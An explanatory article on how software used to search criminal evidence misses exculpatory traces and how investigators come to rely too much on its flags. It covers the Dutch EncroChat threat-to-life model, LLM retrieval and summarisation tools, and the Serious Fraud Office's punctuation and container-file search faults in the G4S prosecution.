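# Errors in AI-Assisted Detection of Criminal Evidence: Missed Traces and Overreliance on Automated Flags

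## How software searches for evidence, and the two ways it goes wrong

Police and prosecutors use software to search for evidence in more material than people could get through by hand. Programs search seized phones for threats, compare a fingermark from a crime scene with stored prints, match a face on camera footage against police photographs, and pick out biological traces under a microscope. Some use machine learning, meaning that their makers fitted them to examples instead of writing out rules. Others do little more than look for words on a list. Both kinds reduce the material to an amount that a person can examine, and both can miss something that matters or flag something that doesn't. Whether an error does harm depends largely on the people who receive the output and how far they rely on it.

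Investigators can't simply do without such tools, because there is too much material to review by hand. Jonathan Fisher KC, who reviewed the rules on criminal evidence for the UK government, reported in 2025 that the largest case at the Serious Fraud Office, the British agency for complex fraud, held 48 million documents. He thought it inconceivable that officers could review and list them all accurately by hand. Ordinary criminal cases pose the same problem on a smaller scale. Kim's *Buried in Plain Sight*, an article for the magazine *Criminal Legal News*, reports that the district attorney's office in Jefferson County, Colorado, handled more than 67,000 videos in 2025, roughly 41,000 hours of footage. The office says that a lawyer there with about 100 felony cases can be responsible for some 400 hours of video. The fair comparison for search software is therefore a hurried and partial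 human search, since a complete and careful one was usually impossible.

### From an item to a flag

A trace is anything an event leaves behind that may show what happened, such as a message, a fingermark, a bloodstain or a camera image. A detector is a program that looks for one kind of trace. It gives each item (each message on a phone, say) a score, which is higher the more the item resembles what the detector's makers wanted it to find. Items that score above a threshold get a flag, which marks them as deserving attention, and go to a person. Items below the threshold stay where they were. Anyone with access to the phone could still open them, but in a large case probably nobody will.

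A keyword search is the crudest version because it gives only two scores, one if the word is present and another if it is absent. Word searches and date filters are standard functions of the platforms that most law enforcement agencies already use, according to Mondaq's *The future of disclosure*, a legal briefing on Fisher's review. A search for violent words would miss "I know where your mother parks her car", which may be a threat, and flag "I'll kill you if you eat the last slice", which is harmless.

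Machine learning replaces the word list with examples. People label some documents as relevant and others as irrelevant, and the algorithm finds combinations of features that separate the two groups. *An Uncommon Task* (2022), which describes the software American civil lawyers use to review documents, explains that these features can be words, phrases, punctuation or metadata (data about the item, such as its sender and time). Lawyers call this technology-assisted review. A program trained this way can flag a threat that contains no threatening words, provided the examples included something like it.

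Newer systems add large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots. In the University of Warwick's *The Role of AI in Digital Forensics*, computer scientist Gabriele Pergola describes SafeSpeech, which combines trained classifiers with language models to find abusive and coercive language in long chats. It groups related messages to assess conversations as well as single lines, and it highlights the phrases that most influenced a flag so that an investigator can dispute the flag. When Pergola wrote, his team and its police partners were testing SafeSpeech on historical cases and had not used it in live investigations. The highlighting should help an officer reject a bad flag, but it can't help with messages the system failed to flag.

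Some tools rank items from highest score to lowest instead of flagging them. In practice, there is still a threshold, which is the point where the reader gets tired or runs out of time and stops.

A miss, or false negative, is a relevant trace that the software does not flag. A false alarm, or false positive, is a flag on something other than what the software was looking for. Recall is the share of all relevant items that the software finds, so a detector that finds 90 of 100 threats has a recall of 90%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are relevant. People often confuse precision with the false-alarm rate, which is the share of irrelevant items that the software flags. If irrelevant items greatly outnumber relevant ones, a detector with a false-alarm rate of 1% can still be wrong in nine flags out of ten.

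All of these numbers measure only detection, which is finding whether a trace of the right kind is present. Attribution is the separate step of connecting the trace with a person. A threatening message on a man's phone may have come from his brother, who borrowed it, or from someone else logged in to the same account. Guilt requires a further inference, because even if the man typed the words, he may have been quoting a film, answering a threat, or joking with a friend who took it as a joke. Similarly, finding a fingermark on a window frame, deciding whose finger made it, and concluding that this person broke in are different judgments, and the last fails if the person left the mark while cleaning the windows the week before. A detector's recall and precision, however high, don't measure the accuracy of attribution or of judgments about guilt.

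### A phone with 100,000 messages

Suppose a seized phone holds 100,000 messages, of which 100 are incriminating. (All the figures in this example are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to real systems.) A detector with 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate scans them all. It flags 90 of the incriminating messages and misses 10. It also flags 999 of the other 99,900 messages, or 1%. The detective therefore gets 1,089 flagged messages, of which only 90 are incriminating, a precision of about 8%.

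The list still saves a great deal of labour. About one in twelve messages on it is incriminating, compared with one in a thousand on the whole phone. At ten seconds a message, the list takes three hours to read, while the whole phone would take almost 280.

Flags should not be treated as findings until somebody has read the messages, because the same detector also flags messages on innocent people's phones. On a phone with 100,000 messages, none of them incriminating, it will flag 1%, or 1,000, compared with 1,089 on the guilty phone. A report that "the software identified at least a thousand suspicious messages" would be true of both phones, so a court could learn almost nothing from it.

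The operator can move the threshold. Lowering it reduces misses but increases false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. The table shows three plausible settings for the same phone. Its last column covers five additional messages that support an alibi.

| Threshold | Recall | False-alarm rate | Incriminating messages flagged | Other messages flagged | Precision | Chance of no flag on any of five alibi messages |
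|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 0.1% | 70 | about 100 | 41% | 99.5% |
| Middle | 90% | 1% | 90 | 999 | 8% | 95% |
| Low | 98% | 5% | 98 | 4,995 | 2% | 77% |

The five alibi messages are ordinary. In them, the phone's owner tells his sister such things as that he has just got off the train in her town, and asks whether she needs milk. He sent them while somebody was committing the offence fifty miles away. A detector of incriminating messages treats these five like the other 99,900, flagging them only by accident, at the false-alarm rate. Each has a 99% chance of not being flagged, so if the flags are independent, the chance that the detector misses all five is 0.99⁵, or about 95%.

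Both assumptions behind the 95% figure are rough. Five messages from one friendly chat resemble each other, so their scores will probably rise and fall together. In the extreme case, where either all five are flagged or none are, the chance that the detective sees none of them rises from 95% to 99%. False alarms are also more common in messages that look a bit like threats, so a question about milk presumably has well below a 1% chance of being flagged. An alibi message that mentions the crime ("they're saying I stabbed him, I was at yours!") would be more likely to be flagged, but for the dull messages that make up most alibis, 95% is if anything too low.

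The advertised 90% recall measures only the share of the 100 incriminating messages that the software flags. It would stay at 90% even if the phone held 500 alibi messages and the software flagged none of them. For alibi messages, the detector's recall is its false-alarm rate, 1%. Lowering the threshold is also a poor remedy, because at the low setting the detective reads nearly five times as many messages and still has a 77% chance of seeing none of the alibi messages.

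It is hard to build a detector for exculpatory evidence, which points away from the suspect's guilt or weakens the case against him, because such evidence has no typical look. Threats resemble one another from case to case, but a message about a train becomes exculpatory only once someone alleges that its sender was elsewhere at 9.40 that evening. A language model could perhaps search for messages that place the owner away from the scene if an officer gave it the time and the place. But the officer would have to think of asking, and somebody would have to measure the recall of that search separately.

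### Why the law cares about the unread messages

People made this sort of error long before they had software to help them. Kim recounts the case of Derrick Ulett, whom a Brooklyn jury convicted of shooting Ruben Alexandre in 2008. A prosecutor had watched lobby camera footage from the building where Alexandre died. It didn't show who fired, and the images were too washed out to identify anyone, so she put it in a box for irrelevant evidence and forgot it. At trial she suggested to the jury that no such video existed. New York's highest court reversed the conviction in 2019 because the footage would have helped the defence to challenge the main eyewitness and showed other potential witnesses, at least one of them a few feet away during the shooting. Prosecutors dropped the charge in December 2025, after Ulett had spent roughly 11 years in custody. The prosecutor had, in effect, judged the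 footage only by whether it showed the gunman, as software built to detect him would, but its value to the defence lay in everything else it showed.

The rule she broke comes from *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), in which the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors may not suppress evidence that is favourable to the accused and material to guilt or punishment, even in good faith. Later decisions established that favourable evidence includes anything that damages the credibility of a prosecution witness, and that evidence is material if there is a "reasonable probability" that it would have changed the outcome. This test gives prosecutors considerable leeway. *The Brady Materiality Standard* (Garrett and Gershowitz, 2026) points to strong evidence that courts often reject claims about withheld evidence because they judge it not significant enough. Under *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995), prosecutors must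 also find out about favourable evidence known to the police and others working on the government's side.

The five alibi messages on the phone are hard to call "known," because the police have them but nobody has read them. Whether *Brady* covers such evidence is unsettled, though *AI Suppression* (Hartline, Shan and colleagues, 2026) argues that it should.

English law starts earlier, with the investigation. Under the UK government's *Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996 (section 23(1)) Code of Practice* (2020), investigators in England and Wales should pursue every reasonable line of inquiry, including those that point away from the suspect. How much this requires depends on the case, and the Crown Prosecution Service's *Disclosure Manual* lists considerations such as what officers expect to find and how they can look for it proportionately. The prosecution must also disclose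 to the defence any material that might reasonably be considered capable of undermining its own case or assisting the accused. This test is easier to meet than the American one because nobody has to estimate whether the material would have changed the verdict.

Yet the Code also depends on someone having looked at the material. It treats material as relevant if it "appears to" an investigator or another responsible officer to have some bearing on the case, and no one can make that judgment about a message no one has opened. In July 2026, to bring the rules closer to practice, the Home Office's *Modernising the Criminal Disclosure Regime* (2026) promised to amend the Code so that officers and prosecutors may use technology to identify relevant and disclosable material without being expected to have every item read in every case. A commentary published by SCL (2026), a society for technology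 lawyers, interpreted this as official approval for identifying material without any human review. The Home Office was more cautious, calling technology an aid to professional judgment, not a substitute for it. The difference may be small for the five messages about the train, since they can lawfully go unread under either interpretation.

### Automation bias and its neighbours

Automation bias, which means giving an automated output more weight than it deserves, can affect whether people look beyond what the software flags. In the usual formal definition, by Mosier and colleagues, people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on automated advice in hiring). This bias leads to two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong output, as when a detective treats a flagged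 joke as a threat. In an omission error, a person fails to notice a problem because the software didn't indicate it.

Omission errors are harder to spot, and they need a careful definition. A detective with 100,000 messages and a week to read them might have missed the alibi messages even without the software. The software has made her search worse only if she would otherwise have searched in a way that found them. Testing this requires a comparison group that works without software. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* included one and found that participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors when the software failed to raise an alert than when they worked without it. The size of the effect may not carry over to police work, where the task and stakes are different, but the mechanism seems likely to. In aviation research quoted in *Black Box Warning*, Skitka and colleagues argued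 that automated cues make people less likely to put effort into seeking other information.

Contextual bias is a shift in an examiner's judgment caused by case information that is irrelevant to the comparison she is making. A fingerprint examiner who hears that the suspect has confessed may find a smudged mark more convincing, although the confession can't change the ridges on the print. Unlike automation bias, this can happen without any software. A laboratory can address contextual bias by keeping the confession from the examiner, but to address automation bias it would have to withhold the software's answer until she had reached her own.

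Confirmation bias is the tendency to give too much weight to evidence that supports what one already believes and to ignore evidence against it. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes it in doctors who have settled on a diagnosis, and a detective who has settled on a suspect is in much the same position. Here the distortion starts from the person's own theory. In practice the three overlap. A flag may give the detective her theory, and she may then defend it even if the software flags nothing more. Identifying which of them was at work in a given case still matters, because hiding the software's output does little to correct an officer who made up her mind before using it.

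The detective conscientiously reads each of the 1,089 flagged messages in its thread, discards the 999 false alarms, and keeps the 90 messages that are incriminating. Her review can reveal false alarms but not misses, because any incriminating message the software missed is among the 98,911 she did not open. After spending three hours or more correcting the software, she may naturally feel that she has checked all its work. Because she has seen it flag too much, she may even become more confident that it has left nothing out.

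In England, the disclosure officer must then list the relevant material that the prosecution does not intend to use, so that a prosecutor can decide what the defence should have. The officer may describe large quantities of digital material in bulk. According to the Home Office document, anything that might meet the disclosure test still needs its own description, but the officer can only single out what someone has noticed. The five alibi messages therefore go into the schedule, if they go in at all, under a line such as "remaining messages from handset". The prosecutor sees 90 incriminating messages and that line. The software gave the alibi messages low scores for a question that had nothing to do with alibis, and each person afterwards worked from what the last one had passed on, without anyone deciding that those messages were unimportant.

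Reading a random sample of the unflagged messages might have caught the error, but a sample could easily miss five messages among almost 99,000. A date filter would do much better in this case. If the phone covers three years, it holds about 91 messages for an average day, and the detective could read every message from the day of the offence, flagged or not, in a quarter of an hour. The English duty to pursue lines of inquiry that point away from the suspect seems to require this old, simple search as soon as he says that he was at his sister's. The search would still fail if the useful messages were from the week before, when he and his sister were planning the visit.

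## Finding threats and evidence in seized messages: the Dutch EncroChat model and its successors

The Netherlands Forensic Institute (NFI), the Dutch justice ministry's laboratory, has built a detector that searches messages for threats to life. The police first used it on messages from EncroChat, an encrypted phone network popular with organised criminals. French investigators placed a software implant on an EncroChat server in Roubaix, began collecting live data from the phones on 1 April 2020, and shared it with the Dutch police. Computer Weekly's *Dutch police used deep learning model to predict threats to life* puts the total at at least 25 million messages. Some discussed killings and kidnappings that had not happened yet. The police had to find those messages quickly, and no team could have read everything in time.

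### From drug talk to death threats

NFI's data team adapted a model that it had developed in late 2019 to recognise messages about drugs. The model used deep learning, a form of machine learning that passes text through many layers of numbers, which are adjusted during training so that the output is right more often. The team first trained it on web pages and newspaper articles to teach it general patterns of language, then on messages from suspected criminals, whose writing differs from that of journalists.

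For the threat model, the team listed "signal words" that people might use when planning a murder or kidnapping, such as "dead", "sleep", "dolls", "pop off" and "disappear". Europol, the EU's police agency, helped compile similar lists in French and English, according to Security Management's *NFI model filtert doodsbedreigingen uit criminele chats*, a Dutch trade report. Police officers labelled messages containing these words as threatening or non-threatening, and NFI trained the model on tens of thousands of such sentences. This process took only weeks because it built on earlier work on drug messages.

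A keyword search for "sleep" would return every message about bedtime along with the threats, whereas the model learns from labelled messages to score them differently. A language model represents each word as a set of numbers that depends on the words around it, so much the same word gets different numbers in "the kids are asleep" and "he goes to sleep this week, 50k" (both invented). During training, the program compares its output with the officer's label and adjusts itself to reduce the error. After enough examples, surrounding words typical of threats raise the score and those typical of bedtime lower it, without anyone writing a rule about sleep.

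Some messages remain ambiguous however well the model is trained. "Put him to sleep at eight" could come from a father or from a man hiring a killer, and a message from the day before or something the police know about the sender may show which. An officer who reads the message can look that up, but probably no officer will read it if the model gives it a low score.

The word list may also have caused misses. If officers labelled only sentences containing a signal word, every threat in the training examples contained one. The model could still catch some threats without signal words, because it can respond to similar words, but "do what we talked about, tonight" contains very little that resembles the listed words. Testing the model on sentences held back from the same collection would not reveal these misses, because the collection would lack such threats too.

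Slang also changes. *Die wagie is geveegd*, an article in the Dutch language magazine Onze Taal, gives the example of *meisje* ("girl"), which drug smugglers were using to mean a container, as in "I put it in that girl". A model unfamiliar with this usage could miss a message about smuggling or mistake it for one about an assault. NFI and the police try to keep up by adding new examples. A larger change may be in how openly criminals write. They were unusually open on encrypted phones while they believed the police couldn't read them, but they have had good reason to be more careful since EncroChat. A model trained on the old messages may do worse on guarded ones.

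### Scores without a published error rate

The model gives each message a score between 0 and 1, and a higher score means a threat is more likely. Specialist police teams use the model, according to *Threat To Life model*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register. Blavatnik School of Government's *The Netherlands* (2026) explains that these teams read the high-scoring messages first, and people decide whether to warn someone or intervene.

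Such a score is easy to mistake for a probability. Suppose that half the sentences in a training set are threats, and that nine in ten of the sentences scoring 0.9 are threats. In live traffic, perhaps only one message in 1,000 is a threat. A score of 0.9 then multiplies the odds by nine, from 1 to 999 up to 9 to 999, so fewer than one in a hundred messages with that score would be a threat. (These proportions are invented, and NFI may have corrected for the difference.)

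NFI also feeds checked results back into the model's training, according to Security Management. This should reduce false alarms, but officers mostly check messages that scored high. A threat that scored 0.05 gets no label and can't improve the model unless somebody also selects low-scoring messages for checking.

The authorities acknowledge in the register that the system "can sometimes have blind spots" (machine-translated), so it may miss threatening messages or raise false alarms. The human check of scores, one of the safeguards they list, addresses only false alarms. Fresh training data, another listed safeguard, may reduce misses if it contains the kinds of threats the model was missing. The entry gives neither recall nor precision, and its impact assessment field is empty.

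In its annual report for 2025, NFI (2026) describes its AI as scientifically validated for forensic use, but again gives no figures for this model. Press reports of NFI's original statement, which offered no guarantee of complete accuracy, contain no figures either. An outsider can't tell from these accounts whether the model finds 60% of threats or 99%.

Published accounts of the Dutch work do report successes. Dutch investigators had warned 22 people by July 2020. The abstract for *Threat to Life* (2023), an NFI talk at EuroPython, mentions dozens of potential victims whom the police warned with the model's help, and NFI (2023) credits its use on EncroChat with preventing assaults, kidnappings and killings. The model may well have helped save lives, but its recall also depends on the threats it didn't find. The successes also don't establish that it outperformed a word search. Britain's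 National Crime Agency, which used keyword searches and its own software instead of the Dutch model, reported that it had prevented 200 threats to life by the same month. Comparing that figure with the Dutch 22 wouldn't show which method worked better, because the Dutch figure counts people warned rather than threats averted.

Measuring recall would be hard even for NFI. Suppose the model missed 250 threats among 25 million messages, or one in 100,000. Officers who read a random 10,000 of the low-scoring messages would have about a 90% chance of finding none. It would take less work to start from violence that the police learned about in some other way. For each shooting or kidnapping that involved an EncroChat user, somebody could search that user's messages for the planning and check what scores the model gave the relevant ones.

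### What a defendant needs from the same messages

When the aim is to prevent murders, the threshold for flagging messages should be low. Checking a false alarm takes an officer a few minutes, while missing a real threat may lead to a death, so it is worth reading many harmless messages to find one real threat.

The EncroChat messages later became evidence. A year after the interception, Security Management reported that Dutch courts were quoting from them every week in large criminal trials. The earlier question had been whether somebody was in danger, but the courts had to decide who had written a message, what he meant by it and what he did afterwards.

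Suppose a man writes on Monday that a dealer who owes him money must "sleep", and on Thursday writes "leave it, he paid". The threat-to-life team needs to find Monday's message, and officers are right to warn the dealer that night even if the man was only boasting. At his trial, Thursday's message may matter just as much, because it bears on whether he ever meant the threat. The model correctly gives it a low score because it isn't a threat. The same goes for messages in which he lends the phone to his cousin, or in which somebody else presses him to agree to the killing. The officers' labels would put all of these in the "non-threatening" class, along with irrelevant messages such as football results.

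Dutch defence lawyers can look for such messages themselves. According to Computer Weekly's *Forensic Institute provides Hansken viewing method for Dutch lawyers*, they can search intercepted messages, including those from EncroChat, from their own offices through Hansken, NFI's search engine for seized data. Previously they had to go to a police station. Search access helps a defendant who remembers roughly what he wrote and when. It is less useful for finding a conversation between two other people about who really ordered the killing, since he may not know it exists.

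### Three phrases in 456 messages

English researchers have applied the idea to violence against women and girls. In July 2024 the Forensic Capability Network, the police's national body for forensic science, announced the results of a 12-month study with the University of Warwick. The researchers used synthetic messages rather than real ones. In one test their model took just over a minute to identify three aggressive and emotive phrases among 456 messages, about 21 times faster than an average human investigator.

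Speed is not evidence of accuracy. The announcement doesn't state how many such phrases the 456 messages contained, how many false alarms the program raised, or how many phrases the human investigators found.

Suppose, generously, that there were exactly three phrases and the model found them all. If its true recall is *r* and it finds each phrase independently, the chance of finding all three is *r*³. That chance is one in eight for a model with 50% recall, and about one in twenty for a model with 37% recall. The one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on recall is therefore about 37%, so a perfect score on three phrases is consistent with a model that misses more than half of what it should find. To raise the lower bound to 90%, the model would have to find 29 phrases out of 29, and for 99% it would need 299 out of 299.

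A larger test on synthetic data would leave another doubt, because people who invent abuse for a test may invent the kind that outsiders recognise. The researchers reported that their models also handled subtle abuse and slang, but gave no count. Simon Cullen, who led the project, said the models were still some way from operational use.

According to the announcement, another advantage is that the model protects victims' privacy by ignoring material irrelevant to the investigation. This benefits a woman who has handed over her phone, but the model ignores anything that doesn't resemble abuse, including any message on her phone that supports the suspect's account. This creates a conflict between privacy and disclosure that choosing a threshold doesn't resolve.

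### How retrieval leaves a message out

The survey *Digital Forensics in the Age of Large Language Models* (2025) describes how language models let investigators go beyond flags and ask questions about a phone's contents in ordinary English, refining them in conversation. A phone may hold more text than a model can process at once, and processing it all for every question would be slow and expensive. Many tools therefore use retrieval, which selects a small part of the text before the model answers.

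The software first splits the messages into chunks. It converts each chunk and the question into embeddings, which are lists of numbers arranged so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It then calculates how closely each chunk's list matches the question's, usually by cosine similarity. This is the cosine of the angle between the two lists when they are treated as arrows, which is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The software passes the highest-scoring chunks, perhaps 20 of them, to the language model with the question. The model writes its answer from those chunks and has no access to the rest.

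Suppose an officer asks where the suspect was at 9.40 on Friday evening. The message that would clear him reads "just got off, do you need milk?" It matches the question poorly because it names no place, day or time (the time is in the metadata, which the embedding may not cover). Twenty chunks containing "where are you" and "Friday night" rank above it. Working from only those 20 chunks, the language model may answer that the messages don't show where he was, even though the phone contains one that does.

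A search can also miss replies. If one chunk ends with "did you take the money?" and the next begins with "no", a search about the money may return the accusation without the denial, because "no" on its own doesn't resemble the query. If the participants called the money "the girl", even the accusation may rank too low to be returned.

In *DF-graph*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) try to fix this. Their software links each message to its replies and to its neighbours in time. It finds the messages most similar to the question, then adds those one link away, which should bring in the "no". It also uses a language model to label relations between messages, including contradictions. In one example, adapted from *Crime and Punishment*, the software links a speaker's denial that he killed the old woman to the reply that he had knelt and confessed. Such links could lead an investigator from an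 admission to a later denial, even one sent days afterwards. However, the researchers acknowledge that the language model may label the links differently from one run to the next.

### What a summary drops

A summary can fail even when the model has access to every message. To summarise a long chat, software often summarises each chunk and then summarises the summaries, discarding most of the text at each stage. This process tends to keep recurring topics but may lose a correction that somebody made only once. The examples in this table are invented.

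| What the summary drops | What the messages contain | What the summary contains |
|---|---|---|
| A qualification | He writes that he will kill the man if he touches his sister again | He threatened to kill the man |
| A negation | He writes that he never told anyone to burn the car | He discussed telling someone to burn the car |
| A later reply | He agrees to be at the flat at nine, and apologises the next morning for not coming | He agreed to be at the flat at nine |

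The summary in the last row is accurate. A careful officer who checks each sentence against the messages will find the message in which he agrees to come and mark that sentence as confirmed. She would have to read further to find the apology, and nothing in the summary would prompt her to do so.

*Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026), a study of the risks of language models in English and Welsh policing, adds other causes. A commercial model's built-in safeguards may lead it to leave out profanities, although the exact words can be essential to proving an offence. Local dialect and colloquialisms may lead it to omit or garble references to people and illegal goods. The paper also notes that there is no agreed standard for a good summary, so nobody can calculate a summary's recall as they would a detector's.

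The content of a summary also depends on the tool's instructions. SafeSpeech, the Warwick team's later tool, produces summaries that focus on harmful behaviour. The University of Warwick says they highlight patterns such as escalation, monitoring, intimidation and back-handed apologies. This focus makes sense for finding coercion in three years of chat, because no single message may look serious. But whether an apology was back-handed or sincere could be the main dispute at trial, and a summary that classes it as abusive gives only one side's answer. An officer with a duty to look for evidence both for and against the suspect would need at least a second summary, with instructions to collect the friendly messages, the denials and the invitations to come round.

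### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Lee and colleagues tested their software on eight sets of messages. Five came from real investigations and were anonymised, the largest with 16,653 messages. The others were a simulated organised-crime case, film dialogue and the adaptation of *Crime and Punishment*. The researchers wrote 35 questions with known answers and compared four methods, all using a May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. They mainly measured whether the methods answered yes-or-no questions correctly. DF-graph averaged 57% over 30 runs, ordinary retrieval 41%, and GPT-4o with a fixed 35 messages and no retrieval 21%. If each run covered all 35 questions, DF-graph got about 15 wrong per run and ordinary retrieval about 21.

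Random guessing would be right half the time, so 57% is a poor result. The weaker methods did worse than random guessing, presumably because many of their answers were neither a clear yes nor a clear no. Current language models would probably do better. The errors included cases with unclear speakers, evidence out of time order and fragmented conversations, all of which an investigator should expect on a real phone.

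The questions fell into five categories: motive, execution, concealment, relationship and confession. No category was dedicated to alibis or other exculpatory evidence. The answer to a question about motive can favour the suspect, but software could still do well on this test while missing exculpatory messages.

Lee and colleagues also asked eight forensic professionals from government-affiliated units to draw a conclusion from each answer alone. They reached the right one 78% of the time with DF-graph and 56% with ordinary retrieval. In about 91% of their ratings, they agreed that DF-graph's answers were grounded in the messages. But each task concerned around 500 messages and took them an average of 41 seconds with DF-graph, so they can't have read most of the messages. Their ratings are better evidence that the answers looked well sourced than that they were complete. DF-graph cites messages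 by number, so readers can check the ones it used, but the citations don't help them find messages it left out.

Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting*, tested a later stage, report drafting. They gave 2,192 records from a public Android dataset to three language models, versions of Gemini, Llama and Qwen that were mostly small or no longer recent, and instructed them to use only those records and to cite them. All three models included all 27 facts that the researchers had listed as ones the reports should contain. By the same arithmetic as for the English test, this puts the lower bound on recall at about 90%, if the 27 are a fair sample of such facts. But because the researchers supplied the records directly, the test did not measure what might be lost in retrieval.

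For a second phone, the researchers had decided beforehand that nothing in its 65 records could support a factual finding, so a correct report would have contained none. The models produced 38 unsupported claims about it. Over the six reports together, the researchers counted 612 claims:

| Researchers' verdict | Claims |
|---|---|
| Supported by the evidence | 424 |
| Unsupported | 163 |
| Contradicted by the evidence | 4 |
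| Overstated, or missing a necessary qualification | 4 |
| Excluded because they had no factual substance | 17 |

The models often drew conclusions that the technical records didn't support. Detecting a file or timestamp on a phone is different from attributing it to a person, because the record doesn't by itself show who was using the phone or what they intended. The models' citations were also unreliable. Gemini got 168 of 189 right, and Llama got none of its 135 right.

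Only four claims were overstated or lacked a necessary qualification, which is mildly reassuring about the first row of the table of summaries. This is weak evidence, though, because the public case covered only records from Google Voice, a calling and messaging service, and each model wrote one report per phone. The verdicts also depended on the judgment of three of the researchers, and the first and second assessments differed on 118 of the 612 claims. The researchers did not count exculpatory facts separately, so it's unclear from the results whether the models handled those worse than the rest.

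In *Scout*, Murtuza (2025) used language models to decide which files an investigator should open first, and tested them on network traffic and on emails from Enron, the collapsed energy company. Smaller models were often wrong and invented details. More background about the case improved the results, but that background comes from investigators and will usually include their theory of what happened. If the prompt describes a fraud, the model will rank highly what looks like fraud. Murtuza's software can also run several models, or the same one several times, over a file. Different attempts may uncover different facts, so this could recover some misses with little extra effort, but several models given the same one-sided prompt may well overlook the same message.

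### Which error is worse

Police officers who discuss these tools in public tend to emphasise that people make the decisions. Jayne Meir, who leads on digital forensics for Britain's police chiefs, did so in the Forensic Capability Network's announcement. Neither she nor Cullen compared the harm of a miss with that of a false alarm in that announcement. In the Algorithm Register, the Dutch authorities list the model's sensitivity as an advantage because it can pick up threats in innocent-looking words, which suggests they mind a missed threat more than a wasted check. For *MULTI-CASE*, Fischer, Metz and colleagues (2024) consulted law enforcement experts about an analysis tool, and the experts asked for transparency and reliability, which covers both errors.

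Calder and colleagues, who are academics, rank incomplete output, whether from omissions or invented additions, among the most substantial risks. They note that a missing passage can harm either side by making a weak case look strong or a strong one look weak.

Defenders of the software reply that unaided reading misses evidence too. Murtuza observes that investigators overlook relevant text among less important material, and Calder and colleagues accept that people also leave things out when they work without AI. They even suggest that an automated tool might make people more alert to omissions. In their example, a video search for a person on a bicycle may miss some frames, but the frames it finds are still a gain if a manual search would take weeks and nobody would do it.

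This argument is good in the case of EncroChat, where the alternative to the model was a word search or nothing. How far it applies to ordinary phones depends on how much a person would have found in the same messages, but neither the English announcement nor Lee and colleagues' study reports this. The argument is weakest for small collections. At the speeds in the English test, a person could read all 456 messages in under half an hour.

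## Documents that never appeared: the Serious Fraud Office's search software

The Serious Fraud Office (SFO) adopted a program called Autonomy Introspect in 2009 to store and search its case documents, and modified it over the years. Autonomy used keyword search and file processing rather than machine learning, but it is one of the best-documented cases of software silently leaving documents out of criminal disclosure. In 2018 the SFO bought a replacement, Axcelerate, and then spent several years moving old cases to it. Two separate faults in the SFO's use of Autonomy came to light later, one in 2022 and the other in 2025.

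### A full stop after the word

The SFO's version of Autonomy found a word followed directly by a full stop only if the search term included the full stop. Suppose an investigator searched a company's emails for "forecast". To use two invented emails, the program would return "we sent the forecast to the Ministry in May" but miss "the Ministry has already seen the forecast." Either email could help a defendant accused of hiding the forecast.

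Programs like this search an index built in advance, which lists each word with the documents that contain it. The fault makes sense if Autonomy's index treated "forecast" and "forecast." as different words. According to HMCPSI's *Serious Fraud Office* (2024), a report by the inspectorate for prosecution services in England and Wales, the marks that caused the problem included full stops and colons. Investigators could get round it by adding the mark to the search term or by using a wildcard, a symbol that stands for any characters. A search for "forecast" with a wildcard at the end would find both emails, but also others about forecasters and forecasting that somebody would have to read.

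The program missed a document only if one of these marks followed the word every time it appeared. If this happens at one occurrence in ten, and occurrences are independent, a document that uses the word once has a 10% chance of being missed. The chance falls to 1% if the word appears twice and 0.1% if it appears three times. Long reports would nearly always be found, and most of the missed documents would be short emails. Minutes of meetings could be an exception. If the minute-taker writes "Patel:" before everything Patel says, a search for his name could miss ten pages of his opinions.

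### The G4S prosecution

In 2013 the SFO began investigating whether the security company G4S had overcharged the Ministry of Justice for electronic monitoring. It charged three former G4S employees with fraud in 2020. To find the material it had to disclose, the SFO ran its own search terms over several million documents, and it gave the defence a list of those terms. Until mid-2022 it did not run any of them with a full stop or a colon.

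The defence learned of the problem from a letter. Christopher Houssemayne du Boulay, the solicitor for Richard Morris, a former chief executive of G4S in the UK and Ireland, recalls that the SFO wrote to him in the summer of 2022 to say it had originally missed a key document supporting Morris's defence "because of the punctuation". The SFO did not explain what that meant, and the defence team then found out how the searches worked. The SFO had also invited the defence lawyers, who had not been told about the punctuation, to propose their own search terms. Maria Shahid, a journalist who covered the case in a feature on the agency, reports that those terms initially failed in the same way.

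On 20 September 2022, less than four months before the trial, the judge found "flaws" in the original search terms, and the court ordered the SFO to run most of them again. The SFO did so, but in mid-December admitted that it could not finish disclosure in time. In March 2023 it offered no evidence, which ended the prosecution after almost ten years of investigation.

HMCPSI found no single cause and criticised poor planning, staff turnover and inadequate records as well as the punctuation fault. One error, which search software did not cause, was in how the SFO listed its own case files for the defence. It listed them as two entries, a shared drive and a shared inbox, and marked both as containing nothing to disclose, but later disclosed a considerable amount of that material.

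The SFO's internal guidance explained how punctuation affected searches. Some of the case team didn't know the rule, and those who did hadn't realised how it could affect disclosure. HMCPSI concluded that the program had worked as its designers intended and that the SFO had formulated its searches badly. That is a reasonable account of who made the mistake, but it understates the part the program's design played. Houssemayne du Boulay, who has used many such programs, says he has never seen another set up this way, so even an experienced lawyer would have had little reason to ask about it.

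### Containers that nobody opened

The SFO discovered the second fault in late November 2025. It affected container files, which hold other files. Examples are zipped folders and the PST files in which Outlook stores mailboxes. Before anyone can search a container's contents, software has to expand it by taking out each email and attachment and adding it to the index. If this step fails, the SFO still has the container, but no search will find what is inside, whatever punctuation the investigator uses. In *Update on the Serious Fraud Office’s e-discovery review*, Emma Luxton, the SFO's director of operations, acknowledged that some items may not have been available for review because of the way Autonomy had expanded some containers (Luxton, 2026).

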